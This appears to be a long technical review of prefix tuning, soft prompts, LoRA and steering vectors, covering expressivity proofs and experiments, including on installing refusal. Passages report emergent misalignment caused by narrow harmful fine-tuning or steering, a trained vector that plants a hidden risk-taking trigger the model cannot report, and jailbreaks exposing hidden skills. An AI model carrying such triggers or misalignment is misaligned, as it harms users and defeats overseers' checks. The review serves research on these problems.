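| Sorting up | Sorting down | 0% |
| Sorting up, sorting down, adding one, adding two | Any one of the four | 90 to 98% |
| The same four | Sorting up, then adding one | 93% |
| The same four | Double histogram | 1% |

The double histogram is not a hard task, since two layers with two heads can solve it exactly. The number of trained parameters was not the obstacle either. On a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA update reached 92%, while a prefix of 12 vectors with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

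Petrov and colleagues see a safety advantage in this limitation, because a prefix should not destroy skills the model already has, whereas full fine-tuning can. They also argue that a prompt can't give a model new harmful skills, so successful jailbreaks indicate that safety training hid such skills instead of removing them. By the same reasoning, a prefix could make a model refuse dangerous requests only if the model could already recognise and decline them. Large models probably can, so this restriction may matter little in practice. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly with toy problems and that the limits may not carry over to models trained on vast amounts of text.

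### Effects on later layers

The proof assumes that the layer receives the same input with and without the prefix. This is true of the first layer, but every later layer receives activations that the earlier prefixes have changed. A prefix can therefore alter attention in later layers.

Petrov and colleagues worked out this effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let tᵢ be the first layer's original output for token i, μ the value of the prefix, and αᵢ the share of attention that token i gives it. The first layer now outputs αᵢμ + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ. If H combines the second layer's query and key matrices, its score for token i attending to token j is, up to a constant factor,

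αᵢαⱼμᵀHμ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ)tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ)μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ)tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The formula is easiest to read when every token gives the prefix the same share α. The first two terms then add the same number to every token j's score, which doesn't change the attention weights. The third term raises or lowers the score of token j for every token that might attend to it, and the last is a weaker version of the original score. Such a prefix could make all words attend more to digits, for instance, but it could not make nouns attend more to digits and verbs more to punctuation. Fine-tuning can do this because it adds a term tᵢᵀΔHtⱼ, which can change the score differently for each pair of tokens.

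A fixed steering vector v has the same restriction. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of word order, if a developer adds v to every token's activation just before an attention layer, the only added term that can change the attention weights is vᵀHhⱼ. This term raises the weights of some tokens relative to others, regardless of which token is attending.

A prefix's effects become more complicated with more layers and MLPs in between, and Petrov and colleagues don't have a proof that covers them. They argue that expressivity stays low because a trained prefix vector interacts with each token only through a single attention score, while only frozen weights combine tokens. The LoRA comparison supports this argument. The LoRA update learned the double histogram even though it changed only the MLPs, so it too had to change attention indirectly, through the inputs to later layers. But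 failing to train a prefix for this task does not show that no suitable prefix exists.

### Transformers built for prefixes

For some transformers, a suitable prefix exists for any behaviour. Many of the results concern *soft prompts*, trained vectors used in place of word embeddings at the model's input. Every soft prompt corresponds to some prefix, because a developer can copy the keys and values that the model computes from it at each layer.

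Petrov and colleagues gave one such construction alongside their negative result. For a vocabulary of V tokens, they built a transformer with one attention layer that reads one token and outputs one token. A soft prompt of a single vector stores a table of V numbers, one giving the desired output for each possible input, and the model looks up the right entry without any change to its attention weights. With ten tokens there are ten billion possible tables, and one trained vector can select any of them, while one ordinary prompt token can select only ten. Petrov and colleagues point out that someone who already had such a table would not need a learning algorithm.

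Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, extended the idea from tables to continuous functions by proving that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere. The prefix vectors serve as control points spread over the sphere. An input attends most to the points nearest to it, and the values at those points supply the output. More points and sharper attention reduce the error. For functions of whole sequences, the construction needs a number of layers proportional to the sequence length.

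Despite the title, Petrov and colleagues chose the transformer's weights for the proof rather than training them. The prefixes may also be too long to be practical. In the lowest dimension that their bound covers, the prefix length that the proof guarantees to be sufficient grows like ε⁻³⁷⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the length by more than 10¹¹³. This is only an upper bound, and shorter prefixes may well suffice. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that a one-layer, one-head transformer can be universal, but it also proves a lower bound on prompt length. The number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorise any dataset grows exponentially with the size of the inputs and the precision required.

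Two other results require less of the model. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the weights don't need a special design, because a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of smooth functions. The soft prompt makes the layer behave like a standard statistical method that predicts an output by averaging known examples, counting the nearest ones more. However, the prompt may need many vectors, or very large ones.

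The failure on descending sort is consistent with the universality theorems, which show that certain transformers can produce any target function given the right prefix, but not that every transformer can. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives a 2023 theorem about one-layer, one-head transformers whose matrices satisfy certain conditions. For each such transformer, there are two input-output pairs that no single prompt of any length can make it produce together. A developer who wants to install a safety behaviour has one particular trained model, and the universality theorems don't establish whether a suitable prefix exists for it.

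### Dilution in large models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix tuning performs poorly in large models. They trained prefixes on Llama 2 7B Chat, removed the prefix positions from the last layer's attention weights, and rescaled the remaining weights. The attention pattern over the real tokens had changed considerably. This is compatible with the proof, since the last layer's input had changed, but it shows that the one-layer limit describes a deep model poorly. The evidence is thin, because they plotted only one example from each of two datasets.

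Wang and colleagues also compared activations in the 18th layer of Qwen2.5-3B before and after tuning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical activations. The similarity was 0.998 for LoRA, 0.824 for a prefix of 32 vectors and 0.796 for a prefix of 64. They treat these figures as a close proxy for changes in attention, which is doubtful because a prefix shifts activations even in a layer where the relative attention among the tokens stays the same. Still, the figures show that a prefix can change a model's activations much more than LoRA does and perform worse.

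Wang and colleagues attribute the limits of a learned prefix to its competition with the text for a fixed total of attention. If every position received the same score, a prefix of 32 vectors would take half of the attention with a text of 32 tokens, but only about 1% with a text of 3,200. The prefix therefore overwhelms a short input and loses most of its influence on a long one. A safety prefix might also weaken as a conversation grows, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

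Their alternative, PrefixMemory-Tuning, leaves the original attention output at full strength and adds a separate term, φ(q)ᵀM. Here q is the token's query, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and M is a trained matrix. The added term depends on the query but doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. The resulting method is closer to an activation adapter than to a prefix. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods on three classification tasks, training on one example per class and averaging over five runs:

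| Accuracy (%) | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| Encyclopedia topics, Llama 2 7B Chat | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Reasoning about dates, Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Emotions, Qwen2.5-3B | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Encyclopedia topics, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
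| Reasoning about dates, Qwen2.5-3B | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

Prefixes came last in every row. A chat model can presumably already name emotions and topics, so a prefix should do well on these tasks if its only weakness is that it can't teach new skills. The results are evidence against the attention-pattern explanation, but they don't establish that dilution is the cause. PrefixMemory-Tuning removes the competition for attention but also adds a more expressive trained component, and either change could explain the improvement. Poor optimisation may also have lowered the prefixes' scores, since Wang and colleagues report only one learning rate and Li and Liang had already found prefixes hard to train directly.

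### A prefix as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a related limit without analysing attention. A model that learns to predict text from many sources has to infer which source the text comes from. Ideally, it does this by Bayesian inference, starting with a probability for each source based on how common that source was in training, and updating these probabilities with every token. A prompt then serves as extra evidence about the source.

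On this account, a prompt can work perfectly if the target is a single task that the model's training covered, because a long enough prompt will identify that task to the model. Prompting may fail if the task calls for behaviour unlike anything in training. It may also fail if the target is a mixture of tasks, because more evidence usually makes a Bayesian predictor more certain of one explanation, and the mixture requires it to stay uncertain between several.

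Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin flips. They trained a small transformer on sequences from coins of every possible bias, then tuned it to predict a single coin that lands on one side 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made the predictions optimal, but none of the possible sequences of six ordinary tokens did when they tried them all.

The second target was a pair of coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with an equal chance of getting either. An ideal predictor for this pair never puts the chance of heads above 80%, however many heads have come up. The original model had learned that any bias was possible, so after ten heads in a row it should put the chance of another at about 92%. No sequence of flips can teach it that only two biases exist, because it infers a heads-biased coin from mostly heads and a fair coin from a balanced sequence. None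 of the prefixes reached optimal performance, and lengthening them from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached it.

The theory covers only ordinary tokens, because the model could not have encountered a trained vector during its own training. Soft prompts improved predictions for the pair of coins, though not to the optimum. They even made an untrained transformer predict coin flips fairly well, which fits the theorem by Hsu and Lai. However, those predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used for tuning.

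Despite the mixture result, a prompt may still be able to make a model refuse some requests and answer others. A single task can call for different responses to different inputs, and a model that has seen many examples of a careful assistant may treat "answer as a careful assistant" as one task. The theory gives more reason to doubt that a prompt can produce behaviour with no close precedent in training, though Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what would count as substantially new for a frontier model.

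### Replacing a prompt token with a steering vector

Steering one token of a prompt can sometimes reproduce the effect of adding another token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove this for a single attention head. They compare appending a prompt token p to the text with adding a vector r to the activation of the last existing token, t. All other activations stay fixed.

To match the effect of the appended token p, the shifted token has to contribute what t and p would contribute together. Suppose that, before normalisation, the head gives t a weight of 2 and p a weight of 1. The shifted token then needs a weight of 3 and a value one third of the way from t's to p's. Moving t's activation one third of the way towards p's gives the right value but probably the wrong weight, so the developer also needs a direction z that changes the token's key without changing its value.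 Adding the right amount of z brings the weight to 3, and the head's output is then exactly what it would have been with the extra token.

The theorem requires some such z to affect the score for the current query q. That is, some z must satisfy W_V z = 0 and qᵀW_K z ≠ 0, where W_V and W_K are the head's value and key matrices. This is a mild condition for one head. If the head's values have 128 entries and the model's activations have 4,096, W_V maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero.

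Maintaining the match as the model writes is harder, because each new token has a different query. Zhu and Zhu show that the same r still works for any query that differs from the original only in directions perpendicular to both the difference between the keys of p and t and the change that r makes to t's key. For any other query, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from this set of matching queries.

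With several prompt or steered tokens, a query usually has to avoid more directions, so fewer queries give an exact match. Measurements on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, followed the same pattern. The error was very small for queries in the matching set, grew with distance from it, and tended to increase with the number of prompt or steered tokens. These measurements included the normalisation and position encoding that the theory leaves out, but they still concern attention outputs at a given layer. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that a steered model and a prompted model will write the same text.

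### Steering only the start of a response

Prompts come before the response, whereas developers often add a steering vector at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu therefore tested what happens if steering stops early. Their method, Prefix Steering, uses an ordinary steering vector rather than a trained prefix, and applies it only at the last token of the prompt and, in some versions, at the next four tokens.

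Zhu and Zhu tested steering on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The five target behaviours were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive or negative sentiment, being polite, putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and leaving it unboxed. They used exam questions or mathematics problems to measure any loss of general ability. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and reduced accuracy less, though continuous steering gave stronger control in some cases. Ordinary prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering worked better for refusal and unboxed answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompts were less effective at preventing boxed answers because the models already tended to produce them.

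Steering one token strongly can partly replace steering many tokens weakly. If an attention head attends equally to ten tokens, shifting one of them with strength 1 adds the same total to the head's output as shifting all ten with strength 0.1. This is exact as long as the shifts don't alter the attention weights. On OLMo 3 7B, the strength predicted by this calculation gave the smallest average difference in attention output of all the strengths tested.

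The attention theorem doesn't fully explain the lasting effect on behaviour. Zhu and Zhu used vectors from averaged contrasts in these tests, not the specially constructed r, though they report that the two correlate strongly. The effect may last because later tokens keep attending to the altered activation, or because the first words influence the rest of the response. In one example, the steered model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering, as a model might whenever its response opens that way. The formatting results are harder to explain by the opening words alone, because the final answer came after a stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

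If the effect on refusal depends mainly on a response's opening words, it could fail when the response starts harmlessly and becomes dangerous later. The tests also paired harmful requests with exam questions, so they don't measure how often the steered models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

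## What low-rank weight updates can reach

A LoRA update to a head's query and key matrices can reverse the head's preference among the tokens of a text, which no prefix on that head can do. LoRA's rank limits what it can change. A rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can change the matrix's output in only eight independent directions. Mathematicians can calculate the rank needed to reach every possible target, and it is far higher than the ranks developers use.

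### Turning one transformer into another

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, begin with a network that has no nonlinear functions. Such a network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, so it acts like the single matrix W_L···W₁. Let E be the difference between a target matrix and this product. A correction of rank R in every layer can change the product by a matrix of rank up to RL, because the ranks add up across layers. Provided that certain matrices are invertible, the smallest possible error is

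σ_{RL+1}(E)

which is number RL + 1 in the list of E's singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The best correction therefore removes the RL largest parts of the difference and leaves the rest, and the error is zero once RL reaches the rank of E.

For networks with ReLU units, Zeng and Lee choose biases large enough to keep the units in the intermediate layers positive, which makes those layers linear. Low-rank updates can then make a frozen network of width D and depth L match any shallower target of the same width, if their rank is at least D times the target's depth divided by L. With 32 layers of width 4,096, rank 128 is enough to match any one-layer network. This works even if the frozen weights are random. By contrast, retraining all but the first layer of a random network almost never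 gives an exact match to a one-layer target.

In a transformer, attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices. Rank-R updates to both matrices can change that product by up to rank 2R, so if the embedding size is D, updates of rank D/2 are enough for any change. Zeng and Lee use this to prove that adapters of rank D/2 can turn a transformer into any other with the same width and number of blocks. The proof assumes that the biases are also trained, that there are no skip connections, and that the weight matrices are square and invertible. Llama 3 8B doesn't meet these conditions, because it has skip connections and each head's query matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 128, so it isn't square.

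For a width of 4,096, the theorem's guarantee requires rank 2,048. A LoRA update of that rank to a square matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 16,777,216 trained parameters, the same number as full fine-tuning of that matrix. However, Hu and colleagues got good results on GPT-3 with rank 4.

The theorem must cover even targets unrelated to the frozen model. When the target is close to the frozen model, the difference between them may have a much lower rank. In tests with networks of width 16, Zeng and Lee found that networks pretrained on the target's data needed a lower rank than random ones. A chat model that refuses a few more requests is presumably close to the original, which would explain why small ranks work. However, the theorem doesn't establish how large the difference is for any real behaviour.

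### The highest rank of one update

LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so the update BA has rank at most r. Some variants start from a nonzero product B₀A₀ and subtract it from the frozen matrix, so that the model still begins unchanged:

W → (W − B₀A₀) + BA

The total change is BA − B₀A₀, which can have rank up to 2r. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* proves that no initialisation that leaves the model exactly unchanged at the start can allow a change of higher rank. A rank-8 adapter can therefore never change one matrix by more than rank 16.

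A developer can get past this limit by merging the trained update into the weights and training a new one. If each new update starts from zero, K rounds can produce any total update of rank up to Kr, but none of higher rank, so reaching rank 2,048 would take 256 rounds at rank 8. The bound applies to each matrix separately. Adapters in many layers can change a model's output in more complicated ways, because their changes combine and pass through nonlinear functions.

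### Counting the directions a prefix adds

In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) prove that a prefix can be strictly more expressive than LoRA for one attention layer and one fixed text. A head outputs an average of value vectors, so the frozen model's output can't leave the subspace that the text's values span. Gupta and colleagues count how many directions outside this subspace each method can add to the values.

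A LoRA update ΔV changes the values by XΔV, where X is the matrix of token activations. The rank of this product is at most the smaller of the update's rank r and the rank t of X, which is the number of independent directions among the tokens. A prefix of m pairs adds m value vectors directly, and they can point anywhere. If ν directions remain outside the original subspace, the largest numbers of new directions are

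LoRA: min(t, r, ν)

prefix: min(m, ν)

The method that can add more directions is strictly more expressive in this sense. When the number of available dimensions doesn't limit either method, a prefix can add more directions than LoRA if m exceeds the smaller of t and r. For a text with 500 independent token activations, a prefix of 32 pairs can add more directions than rank-8 LoRA but fewer than rank-64 LoRA.

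The comparison looks less favourable to prefixes when both methods train the same number of parameters. In a layer of width d, each prefix pair has 2d parameters, as does each unit of rank in a LoRA update to the value matrix. So m equals r, and the two methods add the same number of directions unless t is smaller than r, which would take a very short or repetitive text.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the extreme case, in which t is 1. Token i has the activation aᵢu, where u is the same vector for every token and aᵢ is either positive or negative. The layer should output e₁ when aᵢ is positive and e₂ when it is negative. These targets are unit vectors, perpendicular to each other and to all the original values.

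Suppose the text has three positive tokens and two negative ones. Changing only the queries and keys changes the averages, but the output stays on the line that contains the original values, so it never moves towards e₁ or e₂. Changing the value matrix as well turns token i's value into aᵢ times a new vector. Whatever the rank of the update, the new values still lie on one line, and no single line contains both targets.

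A prefix of two key-value pairs, with values e₁ and e₂, solves the task. The tokens' queries also lie on one line, so the developer can point one prefix key along that line and the other in the opposite direction. Positive tokens then attend mostly to the first pair and negative tokens to the second. Lengthening the keys makes this pattern as strong as desired.

| What training can change | Where the outputs can lie | Lower limit on total squared error |
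|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | the original line | 5 |
| Queries, keys and values | one new line | 2 |
| A prefix of two pairs | anywhere between e₁ and e₂ | 0, approached as the keys get longer |

### Strictly weaker in two senses

The value update fails in this example at any rank, so full fine-tuning of the layer's attention matrices would also fail. Yet Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefix tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning.

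For a single attention head, a prefix and a LoRA update to the queries and keys can each do something the other can't. Petrov and colleagues compared which tokens a head can attend to. A prefix can't change the relative attention among the tokens of the text, so reversing attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 requires the LoRA update. Gupta and colleagues counted new value directions for one text. By that measure, a single prefix vector beats the LoRA update, which adds none.

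Neither result is conclusive for a whole model. The rank-one example leaves out the MLP, and a fine-tuned MLP after the attention layer could easily separate positive tokens from negative ones. The count of directions is for a single text, but the same prefix has to work for every text, while the directions LoRA adds depend on the tokens.

### Prefixes for reasoning

Gupta and colleagues tested prefixes on reasoning, which developers usually teach by changing the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long worked solutions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions, mostly in the sciences. The prefix scored 41.9%, ahead of both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They report that it beat full fine-tuning by about 11%, with responses 34% shorter. With so few questions, the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. On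 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the prefix stayed near the original model's 13%, while the methods that change weights fell to around 10%.

The prefix needed 59% less training data than LoRA, or 46% fewer parameters, for Llama 2 to reach 50% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

A different setup might have made the LoRA baseline stronger. Gupta and colleagues write in their main text that they applied LoRA only to the key and value matrices, although their appendix describes trying other placements, including the MLPs. The appendix also gives the same learning rate for every method on GSM8K, whereas on GPQA the rate for LoRA and prefixes was 100 times higher than for full fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore have learned too slowly on GSM8K, though the same could be true of the prefixes.

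These prefixes did much better than the ones in the PrefixMemory-Tuning experiments, which came last on every task. The training method probably explains part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues tried generating the prefix with a small network during training, as Li and Liang had done, and starting it from the model's representation of real text. Each technique improved accuracy at every prefix size they tested.

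They also looked for the new directions in the trained models. Typically, 70 to 90% of the squared length of the prefix values lay outside the directions that the original values mainly used. That fits the theorem, but it doesn't show that the new directions caused the gains in accuracy.

### When a weight update acts as a steering vector

A rank-one update baᵀ adds b(a·h) to a matrix's output, where h is the activation that the matrix receives, so the input affects only the strength. Writing μ for the average activation splits the addition into two parts:

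b(a·h) = b(a·μ) + b(a·(h − μ))

A rank-one weight update baᵀ adds (a·h)b to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input. This is the sum of a fixed vector, (a·μ)b, where μ is the average input, and a part that varies with h. If a·μ is 5 and a·h stays between 4.8 and 5.2, the update adds almost exactly 5b to the output for every input, and a developer could replace it with a steering vector. If a·h instead ranges from −5 to 5 around an average of zero, the fixed part is zero and a constant vector can't replace the update. Higher-rank updates add a sum of such terms.

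Experiments can test whether real updates are nearly constant. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw broad conclusions from narrow training. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then had to name the city and answer questions about it. In another, it learned to pick risky options, then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In a third, it trained on the inputs and outputs of a codenamed function such as 3x + 2, then had to describe the function.

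A rank-64 LoRA update to the last matrix of a single layer's MLP did at least as well on these tests as LoRA in every layer. Wang and colleagues collected the vectors that this update added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of vectors lay along nearly the same line, so the rank-64 update behaved much like a rank-one update.

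LoRA outputs that lie along one line are not necessarily constant. Wang and colleagues' comparison ignored the vectors' sign and length, so both could still have varied. On the function task, a fixed vector made by averaging the LoRA outputs matched LoRA in early layers, but it generalised worse and less consistently.

Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating LoRA on all three kinds of task. For the cities and functions, however, Wang and colleagues added the constant vector only at the codename's tokens, which they had to specify.

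They also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. With a fixed vector always added at the last token, the model did this almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The vector changes the last token's queries, which can make that token attend to the trigger when there is one. Restoring the original queries in all layers removed the trigger's effect, which supports this explanation. Neither LoRA nor the vector taught the model to report that it had such a trigger, and with either one it scored below the original model on that test.

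### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vectors directly, rather than extracting them from a fine-tuned model. With randomly sampled answers, one vector per layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score rose from 11.7% to 25.8%, compared with 26.4% for full fine-tuning. A single vector in the best layer of the Qwen model reached 40.1%. No single layer matched the full set of vectors under sampling, although several did when the model always chose the most likely token.

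As the shift from an early vector passed through the model, it quickly became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained in later layers. Adding a constant vector at one layer therefore doesn't reproduce the constant vectors that training would choose for later layers.

In the earlier experiments by Sinii and colleagues, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 79.9% on GSM8K with vectors, 85.4% with rank-4 LoRA and 86.5% with full fine-tuning. LoRA may have scored higher than the vectors because its additions vary with the input, but it also had more trained parameters. When a vector matches full fine-tuning, this shows only that a constant change is enough to reach that accuracy. Full fine-tuning may have reached it in a different way.

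### How much of LoRA is constant

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, separated the constant part of what LoRA adds from the rest on a much larger scale. They trained rank-8 updates to every linear matrix of 18 language models, for 17 classification and question-answering tasks and nine other behaviours. They averaged what the update added at each matrix, then ran the model with either this average alone or the update minus the average.

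| Share of LoRA's gain that remained (%) | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 question-answering and classification tasks | 85 | 61 |
| Four traits, such as a language, persona or format | 88 | 33 |
| Three simple rules, such as returning the last word | 92 | 57 |
| A letter cipher and a lookup table | 74 | 26 |

Most of the gain on traits depended on the constant part of the LoRA update. For the 17 tasks, either the constant part or the remainder was enough for most of the gain, and two other ways of removing the constant part left 84% and 75% of the gain. LoRA therefore contains a good steering vector for these tasks, but the gain doesn't always depend on that vector.

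Gröger and colleagues also report that LoRA shifts activations in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between the shifts and their mean on the tasks. LoRA updates with random weights scored nearly as high, at 0.84, because activations for different inputs have a lot in common and so even an untrained update adds a fairly constant shift. A comparison with steering vectors trained separately on the same tasks gives better evidence. The constant part of the trained LoRA shift had a cosine similarity of 0.64 to these vectors, compared with 0.06 for random updates.

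The separately trained vectors, one per layer, averaged 74.6% on the 17 tasks, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for rank-8 LoRA. Raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 64 changed its average by only 0.3 points, so rank did not limit performance. Full fine-tuning reached 71.8%, which suggests the training set-up didn't suit it.

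The cipher and the lookup table use arbitrary rules that the models could not have known beforehand. The constant part of LoRA kept less of the gain on these two tasks than on the others, but a vector trained directly on either task did as well as LoRA. Extracting the average from an update is therefore a poor test of what the best vector can do. The result also shows that constant vectors can store some new information as well as elicit what a model has already learned.

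The clearest failure came from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B. Gröger and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of the model's pretraining and taught each one to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. With the checkpoint from 9 billion tokens, rank-8 LoRA could produce 40 to 42 of them, vectors produced seven or eight, and the constant part of LoRA produced none. With the checkpoint from 105 billion tokens, vectors produced 38 to 41, and the constant part of LoRA produced 37 to 40.

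Gröger and colleagues conclude that a constant shift works once a model has the necessary ability, which they call "potentiality". The argument is partly circular, because they also treat the success of a constant shift on new inputs as the sign that the model had the ability. But the experiment shows that the same behaviour can require an input-dependent update at one stage of training and only a constant shift later.

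### Broad misalignment from one direction

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Edward Turner and others reported that a single rank-one LoRA adapter was enough to cause it.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model judged whether the answers were coherent and misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply. Since the adapter can write only along b, one direction with a variable strength must be enough to start the change, and the later layers must turn it into misaligned answers. The effect was mainly harmful answers to harmless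 questions. They saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak test.

A fixed vector can have a similar effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes adding steering vectors taken from fine-tuned models to the activations of models such as Qwen3.5-27B. Moderate strengths caused the most severe misalignment. But steering at layers 24 and 25 caused almost none, so a fixed vector works only where enough later layers remain to process it.

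It is less clear whether different harmful datasets lead to the same vector. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Soligo and others found in 2025 that they do. Soligo and others extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of each fine-tuned model, and the directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues confirmed a strong similarity between models trained on advice or ordinary chat, but not between those models and ones trained on code:

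| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the model's own direction made it less so. A developer who finds the vector for one kind of misalignment therefore can't assume that removing it will correct another kind. This is evidence against a universal misalignment vector, but each fine-tuned model could still be close to the original model plus a vector of its own.

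Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further a prompt's activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training prompts. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A rank-one update could produce this pattern, since a·h may be smaller for distant prompts. A fixed vector could also produce it, because later layers may respond to the same shift differently depending on the prompt.

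## Behaviours that depend on the request

A model that refuses only harmful requests has to treat them differently from other requests, but a fixed steering vector adds the same values to the model's activations on every request. An example with four requests shows which behaviours this rules out.

Suppose a request with activation h has a refusal score of w·h, where w is a constant vector, and the model refuses when the score is above zero.

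| Request | Harmful? | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a burglary, plainly worded | yes | +1.0 | refuses |
| Help with a burglary, disguised as a scene in a novel | yes | −1.0 | answers |
| How a door lock works | no | −0.5 | answers |
| A cake recipe | no | −3.0 | answers |

The model gets only the disguised burglary wrong. Adding a vector v changes each score from w·h to w·h + w·v, and w·v is the same for all four requests. To make the model refuse the disguised burglary, w·v has to be more than 1.0, but that raises the lock question above +0.5, so the model refuses that too. No choice of v therefore gets all four right. A fixed vector can't change the order of the scores, so it can correct the model only if every harmful request already scores higher than every harmless one.

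Rescaling the score as well as shifting it doesn't help. The lock question's score lies between those of the two burglary requests, so any linear function of the score that is positive for both of them is also positive for the lock question.

### Two repairs

Correcting the mistake requires a second number for each request. Suppose another direction c in the same activations detects harm, and c·h is 0.9 and 0.8 for the burglary requests, 0.1 for the lock question and 0.2 for the cake recipe. Let v be a vector that raises the refusal score by 2.

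A gate adds v only when the reading is above some threshold, such as 0.5. A rank-one update has no threshold and adds v in proportion to the reading:

h → h + (c·h)v

| Request | Original score | Fixed vector | Gate | Rank-one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain burglary | +1.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| Disguised burglary | −1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Door lock | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Cake recipe | −3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

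The gate and the rank-one update both handle all four requests correctly. The gate leaves harmless requests unchanged, but a small error in a reading near the threshold can switch the whole vector on or off. The rank-one update shifts every request a little. A rank-one LoRA update works the same way, except that it takes its reading from the input of the weight matrix it modifies.

Both repairs depend on a direction that already separates harmful from harmless requests. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, measured how well single directions do this. One test used ToxicChat, a set of real user requests labelled for toxicity. At the best layer, a direction fitted to labelled examples classified 89 to 93% of the test requests correctly, depending on the model. A gate relying on such a direction would mishandle roughly one request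 in ten.

The model must also respond to the vector that the gate adds. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly in its activations, so a difference-of-means vector has no effect. For some concepts, steering worked only at late layers.

If no direction at one layer separates the requests, the developer can try other layers or train a nonlinear detector. If that fails too, the developer has to use training, such as LoRA or full fine-tuning, to change the weights of earlier layers until their activations separate the requests, which a gate added afterwards can't do. Even if this works on the training examples, the new direction might represent something incidental, such as whether the request mentions a novel, rather than harm.

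### How a constant vector can act as a gate

The proof that a fixed vector must fail assumes that the refusal score is a linear function of the steered activation. In a real model, nonlinear layers between the activation and the score can turn a constant shift into one that depends on the request.

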